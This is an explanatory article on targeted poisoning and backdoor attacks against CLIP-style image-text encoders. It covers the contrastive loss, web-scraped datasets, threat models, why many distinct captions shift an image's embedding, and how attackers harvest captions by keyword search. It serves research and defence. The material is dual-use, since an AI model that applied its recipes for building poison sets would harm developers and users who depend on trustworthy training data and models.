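# Targeted poisoning of image-caption training data with captions that contain a chosen word

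## Image-caption training and what an attacker wants from it

Targeted poisoning of image-caption data is an attack on models that learn to connect pictures with words from examples found on the web. The attacker picks one picture and one word, then plants copies of the picture in the training data, each with a different caption that contains the word. If the attack works, the trained model gives that picture the chosen label (for example, "apple" for a photo of a bicycle) and handles other pictures much as it would have without the attack. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on models trained on images and text together. Their attack succeeded about 40% of the time with three planted pairs in a dataset of three million.

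They attacked CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021 and other groups have since rebuilt on open data. Most later work on the attack also uses CLIP. The attack relies on CLIP's ordinary training procedure and doesn't require a software bug.

### How CLIP trains

CLIP learns from images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web, without class labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP as two neural networks trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales both embeddings to vectors of length one and compares them by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The result is 1 for embeddings that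 point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposites. Real pairs rarely score near 1. The volunteers who built LAION-400M, an open dataset described below, used a minimum similarity of 0.3 when they filtered out captions that didn't fit their pictures with CLIP.

Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives N true pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024, so each batch held over a million mismatches. Contrastive training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, write out the quantity that training minimises, the loss. In slightly simpler notation it is

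$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_i,\,v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_i,\,v_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle u_i,\,v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_k,\,v_i\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $v_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $\langle u, v\rangle$ is their cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that the model adjusts during training; the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image given the caption.

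Three pairs with invented similarities are enough to see it work:

| | "a red apple on a table" | "a dog asleep on a sofa" | "a bicycle against a wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of an apple | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| photo of a dog | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| photo of a bicycle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

We set $\tau$ = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Dividing the apple photo's row by this temperature gives 3, 1 and 2, whose exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, whose negative logarithm is 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.17 and 0.41 for the dog and bicycle rows, and 0.41, 0.09 and 0.55 for the three columns. The loss is the average of these six numbers, 0.34.

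Now suppose that the bicycle photo arrived with the caption "ripe apples in a bowl", whose similarity is 0.3 to the apple photo and 0.1 to each of the other two. The model assigns a probability of only 0.21 to this caption given the bicycle photo, and 0.11 to the photo given the caption. The loss rises to 0.86, and about three quarters of that comes from the two terms for the false pair. Training changes the encoders to lower the loss, so the strongest pull in this batch is to bring the embeddings of the bicycle photo and the apple caption closer together. The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. The loss can fall if either the picture's embedding or the caption's moves, and the attacker needs the picture's to move.

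### From embeddings to labels

A trained CLIP model has no built-in list of classes, so a user who wants to classify pictures with it has to supply one. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder, and assigns a picture to the class whose text embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model labels images without any training on that task. For ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, OpenAI used 80 templates, including "a toy {label}", and averaged the resulting text embeddings into a single embedding for each class. An attacker who wants a picture to be classified as "apple" therefore has to get its embedding closer to an average of many phrasings about apples than to the averages for the other 999 classes, and moving it close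 to the embedding of one odd caption may not be enough.

The other common way to use CLIP leaves out the text encoder. A user runs labelled images through the image encoder and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings, a procedure called a linear probe. Carlini and Terzis trained theirs on 50,000 random ImageNet training images. The attacker has no influence over those images or labels, but training the probe on clean data didn't remove the poison's effect. In their targeted attacks, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was, which makes sense if the damage is in the embedding that both use.

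Encoders of this type were still widely used in late 2026. *Clipstral* (2026) presents one from the French company Mistral, trained with the same loss on image-text pairs from a pool of about 7.6 billion. Its uses include searching image collections by text, zero-shot classification, and curating and deduplicating large datasets. Chatbots also use similar encoders to process images. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most multimodal language models take in images through a vision encoder already trained for another purpose. CLIP-style training is a common way to produce one. Developers have many encoders to choose from. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 vision encoders with each of three language models to test ways of predicting, with little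 computation, which encoder will work best.

That second use may become less common. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some recent models have no separate encoder at all. In a controlled comparison by Brown and colleagues, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation.

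### What the training data consists of

Much of the text in these datasets is alt text, the short description that a web page's author can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. Authors often fill the field carelessly or use it for advertising. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions mismatched text, boilerplate, spam and duplicates among the usual defects of raw web pairs. OpenAI collected about 400 million pairs for CLIP by looking for text that matched any of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, and never released them. Researchers who study poisoning therefore work with public datasets, chiefly these:

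| Dataset | Image-caption pairs | Source of the text | Poisoned pairs at a rate of 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3,318,333 | alt text, simplified by software | 3 |
| YFCC15M | 14,829,396 | titles and descriptions of photos | 15 |
| LAION-400M | about 413 million | alt text | 413 |

The last column uses the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the total number of pairs in the training set. These rates are so small in this literature that the counts are usually easier to think about.

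CC3M (Conceptual Captions) is the most heavily processed of the three. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes an automatic pipeline that first discards images of unsuitable size or shape and captions that look like search-engine tags. It then discards pairs in which an image classifier recognises nothing that the caption mentions, which removes around 60% of the candidates that reach this stage. The pipeline also generalises captions that contain names, so "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" becomes "Crowd at a concert". Finally, it drops concepts mentioned 100 times or fewer, including "baguette" and "funnel", which leaves about 16,000 concepts.

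YFCC15M is OpenAI's selection from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items. It keeps images with titles or descriptions in natural English, about 15% of the whole, according to OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset*.

LAION-400M comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, took every image with alt text and dropped illegal content, duplicates, captions under five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and pairs whose CLIP similarity was below 0.3. In collections of this kind, the similarity cut removes most of the pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of such filtering, puts the later LAION-5B at 50 billion pairs before the cut, and 5.85 billion remained after it. New CLIP models are therefore trained on data selected mainly with an older CLIP model.

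People set the rules for these filters but do not review the pairs. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, warns users that the collection is "non-curated". The team annotated 3,456 samples by hand and found only three bad captions, which suggests little ordinary noise. But the sample covered only one pair in every 120,000. If somebody had planted 413 pairs in the dataset, a random sample of that size would have had roughly a 1 in 290 chance of including any of them. Removing duplicates would not necessarily help either, because LAION compared web address and caption together, so the same image with a different caption did not count as a duplicate. The filters were meant to save effort and improve quality, and nobody designed them with an adversary in mind.

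Many of the large image-caption datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, though some datasets are distributed as files that include the images. Google's *Conceptual Captions* release is a text file with one column for captions and one for image addresses. LAION's list takes up 50 gigabytes; a 10-terabyte version with the images stayed internal for licensing reasons. Users of such a list get whatever images the addresses return on the day they download them, and these can differ considerably from what the dataset's makers saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, compared the original LAION-400M of November 2021 with their own download from August 2022 and counted 183 million modified images. They found no sign that any of the changes were malicious. The captions are stored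 in the list itself, so an attacker who gains control of an address can replace the image but not the caption.

### The attack defined

Write $X$ for the clean training set and $P$ for the attacker's pairs. The developer unknowingly trains on the union, $X \cup P$. The attacker has chosen a target image $x'$ and a target word $y'$, and has assembled a caption set $C$ of texts that contain the word, typically by searching existing captions for it. The poison set is then

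$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

The attack succeeds if a classifier that uses the trained encoders returns $y'$ for $x'$. Training involves chance, so a single trial is weak evidence of how well the attack works. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the attack success rate, which is the fraction of models that returned the attacker's label.

The attacker wants the rest of the model to keep working. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, none of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so a developer who checked only benchmark scores would see nothing wrong. An attack meant to lower accuracy across the board would probably need much more poisoned data, since, as they point out, neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise. Targeted poisoning needs so little data because all of it pushes the model toward the same mistake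 on one picture.

Backdoor attacks also poison the training data, and the same papers usually study both. In a backdoor attack the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkered patch, to many different images and pairs them with captions for the target word:

$$P = \{(x_i \oplus \text{patch},\, c) : c \in C\}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for pasting the patch onto the image. A successful backdoor makes the model return the target word for any picture with the patch, including pictures the model has never seen. This gives the attacker more than targeted poisoning does, but it requires more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis put the requirement at about 0.01% of the data for a backdoor and 0.0001% for targeted poisoning, or roughly 300 pairs against three in CC3M. Somebody must also add the patch to a picture to use the backdoor, whereas targeted poisoning works on the original picture.

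An attacker who uses adversarial examples takes a model trained on clean data and makes small changes to an input until the model gets it wrong. In targeted poisoning, the attacker does all the work before or during data collection.

An attacker could use poisoned captions to push a hateful image into the search results for an innocent query. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) paired captions about sheep with a single photo of an aeroplane and fine-tuned CLIP on data containing 125 of these pairs, or 0.08% of the total. Afterwards the aeroplane was among the first five results for more than 90% of test captions about sheep, compared with about 3% for a baseline of randomly chosen captions. The poison set is the same kind as before, but they measured success from the word to the picture instead of from the picture to the word. However, their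 poisoning rate was high for this field, and fine-tuning on a small dataset is an easier setting for an attacker than training from scratch on a web-scale one.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The standard threat model (the powers researchers assume an attacker has) lets the attacker add a small number of pairs to the training data and choose both the picture and the caption in each. The attacker cannot change other people's pairs or the training process, and cannot control what users later do with the model, including which data they use for a linear probe.

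Papers differ on what counts as a "small number". Carlini and Terzis calculated that an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set to match the poisoning rates that earlier attacks on supervised classifiers required. They judged that unrealistic and limited themselves to between 100 and 10,000 times fewer. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman wanted strong attacks to test a defence against, so they allow targeted attacks to poison up to 0.05% of the training pairs. That is about 1,660 pairs in CC3M, which one person could plausibly produce, but more than 200,000 in LAION-400M.

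Researchers also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, training algorithm and settings, as do Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman. Yang, He and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the architecture or settings. This difference hardly matters for the basic attack, because building the poison set takes a picture and some captions and doesn't use the model's internals.

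The important assumption is that the poisoned pairs end up in the training set. In most experiments, the researchers put them there themselves. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) instead describes an attacker who has no control over data collection and cannot be sure that any planted pair gets in. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set, a question most experiments leave out. Their attacker controls what certain web addresses return but not the captions. They offered this gap in the research as one explanation for why, as far as they knew in 2023, nobody had yet poisoned a web-scale dataset outside a research setting.

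## Why one image under many captions changes the image and not the word

In ordinary supervised training, the classes are fixed, so if an attacker labels a bicycle photo "apple", the model can fit the example only by changing how it processes the photo. CLIP also trains the text encoder that turns a caption such as "ripe apples in a bowl" into an embedding. Training on the false pair therefore pushes the photo's embedding and the caption's embedding toward each other, and as Carlini and Terzis point out, the attacker does not directly control which one moves.

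The image encoder $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and the text encoder $g_\phi$ has weights $\phi$. For a poisoned pair $(x', c)$ of a photo and a caption, training raises the similarity $\langle f_\theta(x'), g_\phi(c)\rangle$. (The paper has "minimize" here, which is a slip, because its own description of the training objective has the similarity of a pair going up.) The model can raise the similarity by changing only $\theta$, which moves the photo's embedding toward the caption's, or by changing only $\phi$, which moves the caption's embedding toward the photo's. It can also change both so that the embeddings meet in between.

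All three fit the pair equally well, but they are not equally useful to the attacker. If only the caption moves, the sentence "ripe apples in a bowl" ends up among texts about bicycles, and a zero-shot classifier still labels the photo "bicycle".

### Many captions against one picture

Carlini and Terzis address this with a diverse caption set. They argue that the model could in principle change the embedding of every caption in the set, but that changing the embedding of one photo is simpler.

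This is plausible because the photo gets more pulls than any one caption. Similarity is symmetric, so each pair pulls equally on its image and its caption. Suppose the attacker plants 35 pairs that share one photo but have 35 different captions. In one pass through the data, the photo gets 35 pulls, all towards apples, while each caption gets one pull towards the photo. If the attacker used the same caption in all 35 pairs, the caption would get as many pulls as the photo, and the advantage would be gone. By this argument, the number of different captions matters more than the number of pairs.

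Clean pairs also make the captions harder to move than the photo. A caption the attacker copied from the training set also appears there with its own picture, usually of a real apple, and training on that pair pulls the caption's embedding back toward pictures of apples. Carlini and Terzis took their target images from the validation set of CC3M, so the training data included no correctly captioned copies of them. In that case, the poison's effect is limited mainly by the photo's resemblance to other bicycle photos, which the same encoder has to embed correctly.

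The argument has a gap, though. A text encoder computes every caption's embedding with the same weights, so it could shift the embeddings of all 35 captions at once by changing how it encodes the word "apple", which they share. The rest of the data presumably prevents this, because the change would make every clean caption about apples fit its picture less well, which would raise the loss. The argument therefore depends on the training set having plenty of clean pairs that contain the target word, a condition that Carlini and Terzis do not discuss.

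The captions also have to be similar enough for one photo embedding to match them all. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the text embeddings of poisoned captions in a backdoor attack correlate much more strongly with one another than those of ordinary captions. The poisoned captions came from templates with the target word filled in, so captions from the web would probably cluster less tightly.

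### A worked example in two dimensions

An angle is enough to describe a vector of length one in a plane, and the cosine similarity of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. In this example, texts about bicycles are at 0°, and texts and photos about apples are at 90°. The target photo, which shows a bicycle, starts at 0° with coordinates (1, 0). An apple caption starts at 90° with coordinates (0, 1), so its similarity to the photo is 0.

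We can treat each pair as a spring that pulls its two members together with a force proportional to the angle between them. With one poisoned pair, there are three springs in a row. The first joins the bicycle texts to the target photo and represents the photo's resemblance to other bicycle photos. The second is the poisoned pair, which joins the photo to the caption. The third is a clean pair, which joins the caption to its own apple photo at 90°. If the springs are equally strong and the two outer ends stay fixed, each spring stretches by 30°, so the target photo comes to rest at 30° and the caption at 60°.

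Their similarity is now cos 30°, or 0.87, so the model has fitted the false pair quite well. But the attack has failed, because the photo is still closer to the bicycle texts than to the apple texts, and a classifier returns "bicycle".

With four different captions, each tied to its own apple photo, the target photo comes to rest at 60° and the captions at 75°. The forces on the photo balance there because the bicycle spring pulls it back with a force of 60 and the four captions pull it forward with 15 each. The photo ends up closer to the apple texts than it did with a single caption, and each caption moves only 15°, half as far as the single caption did.

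If the attacker instead plants one caption four times, the photo stops at 40° and the caption at 50°, and no number of repetitions would move the photo past 45°. With $n$ different captions, the photo stops at $90n/(n+2)$ degrees, which approaches 90° as $n$ grows.

| Poisoned pairs | Photo | Captions | Photo's similarity to bicycle texts | Photo's similarity to apple texts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
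| none | 0° | 90° | 1.00 | 0.00 | bicycle |
| one caption | 30° | 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | bicycle |
| one caption, four times | 40° | 50° | 0.77 | 0.64 | bicycle |
| four different captions | 60° | 75° | 0.50 | 0.87 | apple |
| ten different captions | 75° | 82.5° | 0.26 | 0.97 | apple |

The spring model omits the part of CLIP's loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart, and its spring strengths are guesses that affect the result. If the bicycle spring were only a quarter as strong as the others, a single caption would move the photo to 60°. An attacker whose photo is held weakly may therefore need much less variety than the table suggests.

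### Evidence that the image encoder changes

Carlini and Terzis argue for caption diversity but did not compare one caption repeated many times with many different captions. Their linear-probe results are still good evidence that the photo's embedding moved, because a linear probe doesn't use the text encoder.

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, located the change more directly by swapping encoders. They reproduced Carlini and Terzis's backdoor attack, starting from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, and then recombined the encoders of the poisoned model with those of a clean one. For each combination they measured how often pictures with the trigger patch got the attacker's label on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes:

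| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | 9.91% | 9.94% |
| Poisoned image encoder | 99.99% | 100.00% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The poisoned image encoder was enough on its own, and the poisoned text encoder contributed almost nothing. This was a backdoor rather than an attack on a single photo, and the model was trained on clean data before the poisoned data. The diversity argument still predicts the same outcome for a backdoor, because the same patch appears in every poisoned pair while the captions vary.

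Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, make a slightly different version of the claim about diversity. They say a diverse caption set ensures that the poison affects the image encoder and not just the projection layers, which map an encoder's output into the space that images and texts share. But in their account of training, the representations of both the photo and the captions change. Clean pairs about the same subject change the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. A poisoned pair has few others like it, and the similarity between its photo and caption grows more slowly early in training. As the model fits the poisoned pairs, the photo's representation moves away from those of similar photos, and the captions' representations move away from those of other captions about the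 target word.

The two accounts are compatible if the photo moves further than the captions, as it does in the example with four captions. Neither paper measured how far the photo or the captions moved.

### Image-side and word-side aims

The attacks described so far have an image-side aim, in which the attacker starts from a picture and tries to make the model mislabel it. An attacker with a word-side aim starts from a word and tries to make a search for it return a chosen picture. *ToxicTextCLIP* treats these as two uses of the same poison set, which pairs one photo with many texts about another class. The poisoned model labels the photo as that class and also returns it when a user searches for the class. Nightshade, an attack on image generators, is also word-side because it makes a word in a prompt produce the wrong kind of picture.

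"Image-side" and "word-side" describe what the attacker wants, not which encoder changes. An image-side attacker needs the photo's embedding to move, while a word-side attacker only needs the query and the picture to end up close together, whichever of them moved. Carlini and Terzis note that their difficulty disappears for an attacker who accepts an error on either side. They also say they have confirmed that the text encoder can be attacked, but give no figures.

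Success at one aim does not guarantee the other. A photo gets the label "apple" if it is closer to "apple" than to the other class names, but to come first in a search for apples, it has to be closer to "apple" than every other picture in the collection, including those of real apples. In the worked example with four captions, the bicycle photo is at 60° and gets the label "apple", but a search for apples is at 90° and would return the real apple photos first.

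The reverse can also happen. Suppose the text encoder moved all apple texts from 90° to 40° and every photo stayed put. The apple texts would then be closer to the bicycle photos at 0° than to the apple photos at 90°, so a search for apples would return bicycle photos first. Each bicycle photo would keep its correct label because the bicycle texts would still be closest to it.

Xiang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in practice. The reproduced backdoor gave the attacker's label to almost every patched picture but scored only 0.0001 on their measure of image-text retrieval.

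### Yang, He and colleagues' word-side attacks

Yang, He and colleagues designed their attacks for image search. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP for ten epochs (passes through the data) on two small datasets, Flickr-PASCAL (roughly 160,000 pairs) and the larger COCO. They then searched the test pictures with captions the model had not seen in training.

Attack I pairs texts about one class with a single picture from another. Attack II pairs such texts with many pictures from the other class, and succeeds if the texts return pictures of that class that were not in the training data. Attack III combines two Attack II goals.

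The main measures of success were Hit@K, the share of queries for which a target picture is among the first K results, and MinRank, the position of the highest-ranked target picture. The table gives the average MinRank over all queries, with baseline figures in brackets.

| Attack | Texts and the pictures they should return | Poisoning rate | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | sheep, one aeroplane photo | 0.08% | 0.968 (0.032) | 2.2 (79.2) |
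| I | boats, one dog photo | 0.24% | 0.784 (0.036) | 12.7 (153.9) |
| II | sheep, aeroplanes | 0.08% | 0.936 (0.200) | 2.2 (51.0) |
| II | boats, dogs | 0.24% | 0.516 (0.116) | 15.3 (123.1) |
| III | sheep, aeroplanes | 0.16% for both goals | 0.976 (0.216) | 2.2 (46.6) |
| III | sofas, birds | same run | 0.552 (0.208) | 12.8 (33.9) |
| III | boats, dogs | 0.52% for both goals | 0.604 (0.120) | 13.9 (125.4) |
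| III | zebras, trains | same run | 0.516 (0.032) | 12.8 (288.5) |

The sheep, sofa, aeroplane and bird rows are from Flickr-PASCAL and the others from COCO. In the sheep-and-aeroplane attack described earlier (Attack I on Flickr-PASCAL), Hit@1 was 0.320 and Hit@5 was 0.928 (0.918 in the paper's introduction), so the aeroplane was usually near the top but not first. Each test caption described a particular sheep photo in the collection, and that photo probably ranked first in many of the searches. The test set had 25 sheep photos, so an average rank of about two means the aeroplane usually ranked above nearly all of them.

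Accuracy on ordinary searches hardly changed. On Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@10 for finding the correct picture from its caption was 0.971 for the clean model and 0.973 after Attack I.

Attack II is harder because it has to work for aeroplane photos the model has never seen. On Flickr-PASCAL it did almost as well as Attack I. On COCO it moved dog photos a long way up the results for boat captions but rarely to the top, with a Hit@1 of 0.012.

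Sheep and aeroplanes could have been a lucky choice, so Yang, He and colleagues also ran Attack II on every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes. In most cases the average MinRank was around 10. The clear exception was "person". Getting the model to return pictures of people was harder, whatever the texts were about. The researchers attribute this to the many pictures from other classes that also show people, such as a "chair" photo of several people sitting together. By their account, the training data therefore contains many more clean pairs about people than the labels indicate, and these dilute the poison. That would fit the idea that clean pairs limit what poisoning can change. But the measure may be partly responsible, because test pictures of people that carry another label could rank high without counting as hits, which would push the labelled ones down.

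The attacks also worked on queries that did not contain the word "sheep". Yang, He and colleagues used no fixed trigger word, and some of their sheep captions mentioned only lambs. In another experiment, they poisoned a different dataset, Visual Genome, where they found texts about sheep by searching for "sheep", "lamb" or "goat". When they then tested the model on Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@5 was 0.880, against a baseline of 0.176. The model had learned to associate the aeroplanes with the subject of the captions, not only with the word "sheep".

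All these experiments began with a pretrained model. *ToxicTextCLIP* used the same kind of poison as a baseline when training from scratch, on a million pairs each from CC3M and YFCC15M. With 24 target photos and 35 texts for each, the model assigned the attacker's class to 62.5% of the photos on CC3M and 66.7% on YFCC15M. These figures measure the effect on the photos, and the paper gives none for the effect on the words in their captions.

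It does report a word-side backdoor in a model trained from scratch. The attacker adds a rare letter combination, the trigger, to captions and pairs them with photos of boats. The simple version of this attack used randomly chosen captions. On CC3M, when the trigger was added to a test caption, the model ranked a boat photo first 72% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. The trigger recurs while the pictures and the rest of the text vary, so the diversity argument would predict a change in how the model represents the trigger.

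### Which encoder a word-side attack changes

To find out which encoder does the work, Yang, He and colleagues repeated Attack II with one encoder frozen, so that training could change only the other. The averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL were:

| Encoders that training could change | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| image encoder only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
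| text encoder only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
| neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 83.6 |

Changing either encoder alone is enough for a word-side attack, as one would expect if only the distance between query and picture matters. Changing only the image encoder gave the better average rank, while changing only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often. A single run on COCO showed the same pattern.

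The paper does not explain this difference, but there is a fairly natural explanation. When only the image encoder changes, aeroplane photos move in among the sheep photos, but the query's own sheep photo can still rank above them. When only the text encoder changes, the query moves away from the sheep photos, so an aeroplane photo can more easily rank first.

Yang, He and colleagues also compared the embeddings from poisoned and clean models, but their results conflict. The main text concludes that image embeddings changed more. In five repetitions on Flickr-PASCAL, however, the average cosine distance was 0.103 for texts and 0.094 for images, and a significance test supported the larger change in texts. When they kept only one caption per picture, images changed more, at 0.047 against 0.044 for texts. The differences are small, and the order seems to depend on how many captions each picture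 has. The distances are also averaged over test samples that mostly have nothing to do with sheep or aeroplanes, so they reveal little about how the model fitted the poisoned pairs, and the frozen encoders are better evidence of that.

Xiang and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that poisoning captions does not by itself give an attacker control of the text encoder. They reproduced an attack from *ToxicTextCLIP*, swapped encoders as before, and found no combination in which the poisoned text encoder carried the effect. But their reproduction hardly worked. Its Hit@5 on the attack's own task was 0.075, and the best variant they tried reached 0.215, whereas *ToxicTextCLIP* reported 0.989 for its trigger word on a different test. The swap test showed no effect even with both encoders poisoned, so it could not show which encoder carried the effect.

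A word-side attack can work through the text encoder. Xiang and colleagues directly trained one to treat a triggered text about cars as a text about aeroplanes, while the image encoder stayed clean. The triggered text then matched 99.1% of the aeroplane pictures. This attack requires more power than a data poisoner has, because the attacker must alter the model's weights and get others to use the altered copy.

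## How the captions are chosen

The caption set $C$ contains the texts that the attacker pairs with the target image. It is strictly a list, because some attackers repeat captions. Each caption gives one poisoned pair, so the length of $C$ determines the size of the attack. Carlini and Terzis require only that the captions be related to the label. In practice, most captions contain the target word or a synonym, and the methods differ mainly in where the captions come from. An attacker can copy captions from existing data, fill in templates, or have a model write new ones.

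### Keyword search

The simplest method is a text search. For a target word $w$ and a corpus $X$ of image-caption pairs, the attacker collects

$$C = \{c : (x, c) \in X \text{ and } c \text{ contains } w\}$$

and uses as many of the matches as the attack needs. The pictures that came with these captions play no part in the poison set.

Carlini and Terzis call this method naive but found that it works. In their example, a search for "basketball" finds "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", which is what the attacker wants. ("Sports team" seems to come from CC3M's software, which replaces names with general terms.) The search also finds "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes a hoop and not a ball. They argue that such captions do little harm to the attack because most of the matches are correct. They don't report what share of the matches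 was wrong, or how the success rate changes as that share grows.

Researchers who count how often captions mention an object face the same errors and have described them in more detail. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched LAION's captions for the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes. They could do this quickly, retrieving 400 million captions in five hours. But a search for "tiger" also returns captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods, and "samoyed" can mean a breed of dog or a member of a Siberian people.

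A plain string search also finds words inside other words, such as "apple" in "pineapple". *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), another study of word counts, uses an index that lists the captions containing each single word, which should avoid this problem. For a name of several words, it selects only the captions listed under every word, so a search for "polar bear" could presumably return a caption in which the two words are far apart.

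Negation also causes errors, since a search for "apples" will match a caption that contains "no apples". These errors may be harmless, because text encoders like CLIP's tend to handle negation badly and may give the two phrases similar embeddings.

Here are ten invented captions that a search for "apple" would return, sorted for an attacker who wants the fruit:

| Invented caption | Use to the attacker |
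|---|---|
| a red apple on a wooden table | useful |
| child biting into a green apple | useful |
| apples for sale at a farmers' market | useful |
| sliced apple with peanut butter | useful |
| basket of freshly picked apples | useful |
| hand holding a half-eaten apple | useful |
| new Apple laptop on an office desk | misleading: the company |
| pineapple on a beach towel | misleading: a word inside another word |
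| white blossom on an apple tree in spring | misleading: a compound, and a tree without fruit |
| bowl of pears, no apples left | misleading: negation |

A short calculation gives an idea of how much the four misleading captions matter. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the embeddings of the captions, and ignore everything else that acts on the target photo. The embedding with the highest total similarity to all the captions is their sum, scaled to length one:

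$$u = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_n}{\lVert c_1 + \dots + c_n \rVert}$$

Suppose the six useful captions all have the same embedding, and the four misleading ones are at right angles to the useful ones and to each other. The sum of the ten embeddings then has length $\sqrt{6^2 + 4}$, or 6.3, and the photo's similarity to the useful captions is 6/6.3, or 0.95. The four misleading captions lower the similarity only slightly because they pull the photo's embedding in different directions.

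If all four were about the company and shared one embedding, the length would be $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2}$, or 7.2, and the similarity would fall to 0.83. A larger caption set doesn't help. With 600 useful captions out of 1,000, the similarity stays above 0.999 if the errors are scattered, but it is still 0.83 if they share one embedding.

Most of Carlini and Terzis's captions are correct, but an attacker needs fewer correct captions than that when the errors are scattered. Even 200 useful captions out of 1,000 would give a similarity of 0.99. A correct majority matters when the word has a second common meaning. Errors also matter more in very small sets. If two of three captions are wrong in unrelated ways, the similarity is only 0.58.

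Captions about Apple the company are probably a bigger problem in LAION than in CC3M, because the software used to build CC3M removes many names. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless used a plain keyword search on LAION-400M, with "apple" as their example. For each of ten ImageNet labels, they took 1,000 captions containing the label, and they don't describe sorting them by meaning. Six of the ten target images got the intended label. Carlini and colleagues don't report which four failed, so the result doesn't show whether ambiguous words work less well.

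In the same experiment, they also built caption sets without any keyword, pairing each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's index marks as unsafe. A safety filter based on CLIP then flagged nine of the ten pictures. The captions presumably shared a broad subject but no single word.

### Cleaning up the matches, and other ways to find captions

Parashar and colleagues removed captions that used the word in the wrong sense by asking a language model whether the word in each caption matched a given definition. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that passed were correct on a small validation set, so some errors remained. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* also runs an image tagger to count the pairs in which both the picture and the caption match the object.

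That check catches a different problem, which is that a caption can mention apples while its picture shows none. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), which counts words in LAION-400M, warns that its figures measure how often captions mention a thing, not how often they describe something visible. The mismatch could matter to an attacker who copies such a caption, because the original pair is usually still in the training data and teaches the model to associate the caption with that picture. If the picture shows a kitchen, the model will learn to associate the target photo partly with kitchens.

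Keyword search also misses captions that use another name for the same thing. Parashar and colleagues had a language model list synonyms, and found "ATM" ten times as often in LAION as "cash machine". But synonyms can introduce errors. The model's list for "tiger" included "big cat", which is easy to confuse with ImageNet's "tabby cat", so they kept only the synonyms that a text encoder placed closest to the right class.

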